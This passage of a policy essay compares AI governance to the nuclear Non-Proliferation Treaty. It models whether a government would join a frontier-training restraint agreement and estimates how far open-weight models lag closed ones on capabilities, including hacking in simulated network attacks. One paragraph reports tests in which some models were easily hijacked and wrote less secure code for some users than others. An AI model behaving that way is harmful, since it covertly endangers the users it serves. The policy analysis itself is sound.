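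AI is also useful for far more than nuclear technology is. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and most countries manage without it. Almost any office, laboratory or army could use a capable model. Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* that nothing in an AI system separates peaceful uses from harmful ones, since a model that helps design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They overstate the contrast with nuclear technology, because enrichment can serve both reactors and bombs, but they are right about AI. A government that gave up frontier AI would give up a good deal of ordinary economic growth, which no NPT member did by giving up the bomb. Denying other countries access by keeping models closed would therefore probably cause more resentment than the NPT has, and publishing useful models would probably relieve more of it.

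Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies build most AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. If Amazon publishes a model while the State Department asks others for restraint, American officials can say the two are unrelated. That excuse would be weak if the government officially encouraged open release. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. Under a similar rule for AI, Washington could not ask others to hold back a kind of model its companies were free to publish.

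Private ownership weakens the case for openness too, because Washington can't promise releases it doesn't control. The Manhattan Institute complains that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, and that the leading laboratories don't publish even their older models. A ministry that relied on American open weights couldn't be sure of ever getting a newer version.

A fixed cut-off date like the NPT's would not last in AI. AI Frontiers argues that nuclear weapons have a binary value, because even an old, crude bomb changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. An Indian company that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 has roughly the capability that the best publicly available closed model had at the start of September, which would have made it a "have" then but leaves it a "have-not" by December.

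Staying a few months behind the best closed models is a milder grievance than permanent exclusion, at least for a bank that wants to write software, but the delay could be the main problem for anyone defending a power grid. AISI values the lag because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Countries without that access don't get that time, which is why India wanted to join Project Glasswing. An older open model would not have met its request.

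Gaps between countries in computing power last longer than gaps in models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, and about 10 percent to China. AI Frontiers also allows that superintelligence might one day give its creator a lasting advantage. In that case, AI would have haves and have-nots much as nuclear weapons do, and no country would be satisfied with access to last year's model.

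### A government decides whether to join

An invented example shows how fairness and self-interest could combine. Suppose a government must decide whether to join an agreement under which it would give up training frontier models. It joins if

10a + 6p − 7 − u > 0

The variable *a*, from 0 to 1, is the share of the value of AI access that the government can get only through the agreement, and *p* is the chance that other countries comply. The unfairness penalty, *u*, is how much the government dislikes the terms. The 7 is what the government loses by giving up a national frontier programme, the 10 is the weight it puts on access, and the 6 is the weight it puts on its neighbours' restraint.

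| Situation | a | p | u | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models, with access for members | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 3.8, so it joins |
| Open release | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | −3, so it refuses |
| Open release without any resentment | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | −1, so it refuses |
| An intermediate case | 0.6 | 0.7 | Varies | It joins if u is below 3.2 |

In the closed case, the government resents the terms but joins anyway, as many states did with the NPT in 1968. Open release lowers *a* because the government can download most of what the agreement offers. It also lowers *p* because a neighbour can start from published weights and improve them, which takes less computing than training a model from scratch and is harder for inspectors to notice.

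The agreement could still fail without any resentment. The government might think the United States generous and fair, but refuse membership because it no longer offers enough to justify what the government would give up. The government would not necessarily be worse off, since it would have the model and its freedom, but whoever wanted the restraint would lose out.

In the intermediate case, the government's decision depends on the size of the unfairness penalty, *u*. It joins if *u* is 3 but not if *u* is 3.5. The nuclear record suggests that the penalty is usually modest, so it would change decisions mainly where the other considerations are nearly balanced.

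Hedlin in effect predicts that openness would raise *p* and lower *u*, which could be enough for the government to join. With *a* at 0.3 and no unfairness penalty, it joins once *p* exceeds two-thirds. But each 0.1 reduction in *a* lowers the value of joining by a full point, and *p* has to rise by about 0.17 to make up for it. The weights would also differ between countries. China has its own frontier models, so it would care little about access to American ones and almost entirely about American compliance. Openness could therefore make a deal with China easier while giving Kenya less reason to join.

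The rule does not account for free-riding. A government may benefit from its neighbours' restraint without joining the agreement, which gives it a reason to stay out. The rule also omits any effect of unfairness on *p*, which could change if resentful members cheat more.

### How far behind are open models?

As the lag between open and closed models shrinks, an agreement can offer less that isn't already freely available. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It tested them on 70 short tasks and in simulated attacks on company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, matched the best closed models of four months earlier. In the main network simulation, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven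 months earlier, at roughly half the cost per run.

AISI warned against applying the figure to other abilities, but the general lag looks similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's testing centre, rated the model's overall capabilities level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before. In a newer comparison, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score as each open model. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. The closed-model companies may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private.

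The lag on hacking has probably not shrunk since July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind. They used a different method from AISI, so the two estimates don't prove that the gap widened. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. When closed models improve this quickly, a six-month lag means a larger difference in ability.

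Mozilla's figures allow a rough conversion from months to *a*. They concern the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. By Mozilla's estimate, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and open models are about 4.4 months behind. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If the value of a model were proportional to task length, the free model would supply 1/1.74 of it, or 57 percent, and the other 43 percent would be available only from the closed model. For a lag of *L* months,

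a = 1 − 2^(−L/5.5)

This assumes that the agreement is the only way to get the closed model. If American companies also sold access to non-members, *a* would be even lower. Applying the same doubling time to every measure is crude, particularly for hacking, but it gives an idea of the range.

| Lag | Months | a | With p = 0.7, joins if u is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model, December (Raschka) | 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
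| Hacking, low estimate, July (AISI) | 4 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| Task length, September (Mozilla) | 4.4 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Best American open model, December (Raschka) | 5.8 | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| Hacking, high estimate, July (AISI) | 7 | 0.59 | 3.1 |

With today's best open model, even slight resentment would keep this government out of the agreement. But *a* depends on what a country wants the model for. Mozilla finds that open and closed models can both do tasks that take less than eight hours, so a ministry that has only such tasks would gain almost nothing from the agreement. A cyber defence agency whose attackers use the newest models might put *a* close to 1.

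American open releases barely affect these numbers at present. If Ergo disappeared, other countries could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and *a* would stay at 0.32. If the Chinese models disappeared, *a* would rise to 0.52. However, an American release does reduce what the agreement can offer a government that rules out Chinese models because it doesn't trust them. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were much easier to hijack than American ones, and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others.

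An agreement could offer computing power instead of access to models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the class of models with about three trillion parameters, and a country needs many chips to run a model that size for its hospitals and schools. Publishing weights doesn't provide those chips, so guaranteed computing time would still be valuable even if every model were free.

Staged release could also keep *a* high, because the publisher chooses the delay. If the newest model anyone could download were a year old, *a* would be 0.78 under the formula, almost the same as in the closed case. Other countries would still get a steady supply of models that nobody could take away. An American schedule can't achieve this alone while a Chinese company publishes models that are two or three months behind. Unless Beijing accepted a similar delay, Washington wouldn't have much access to offer other countries.
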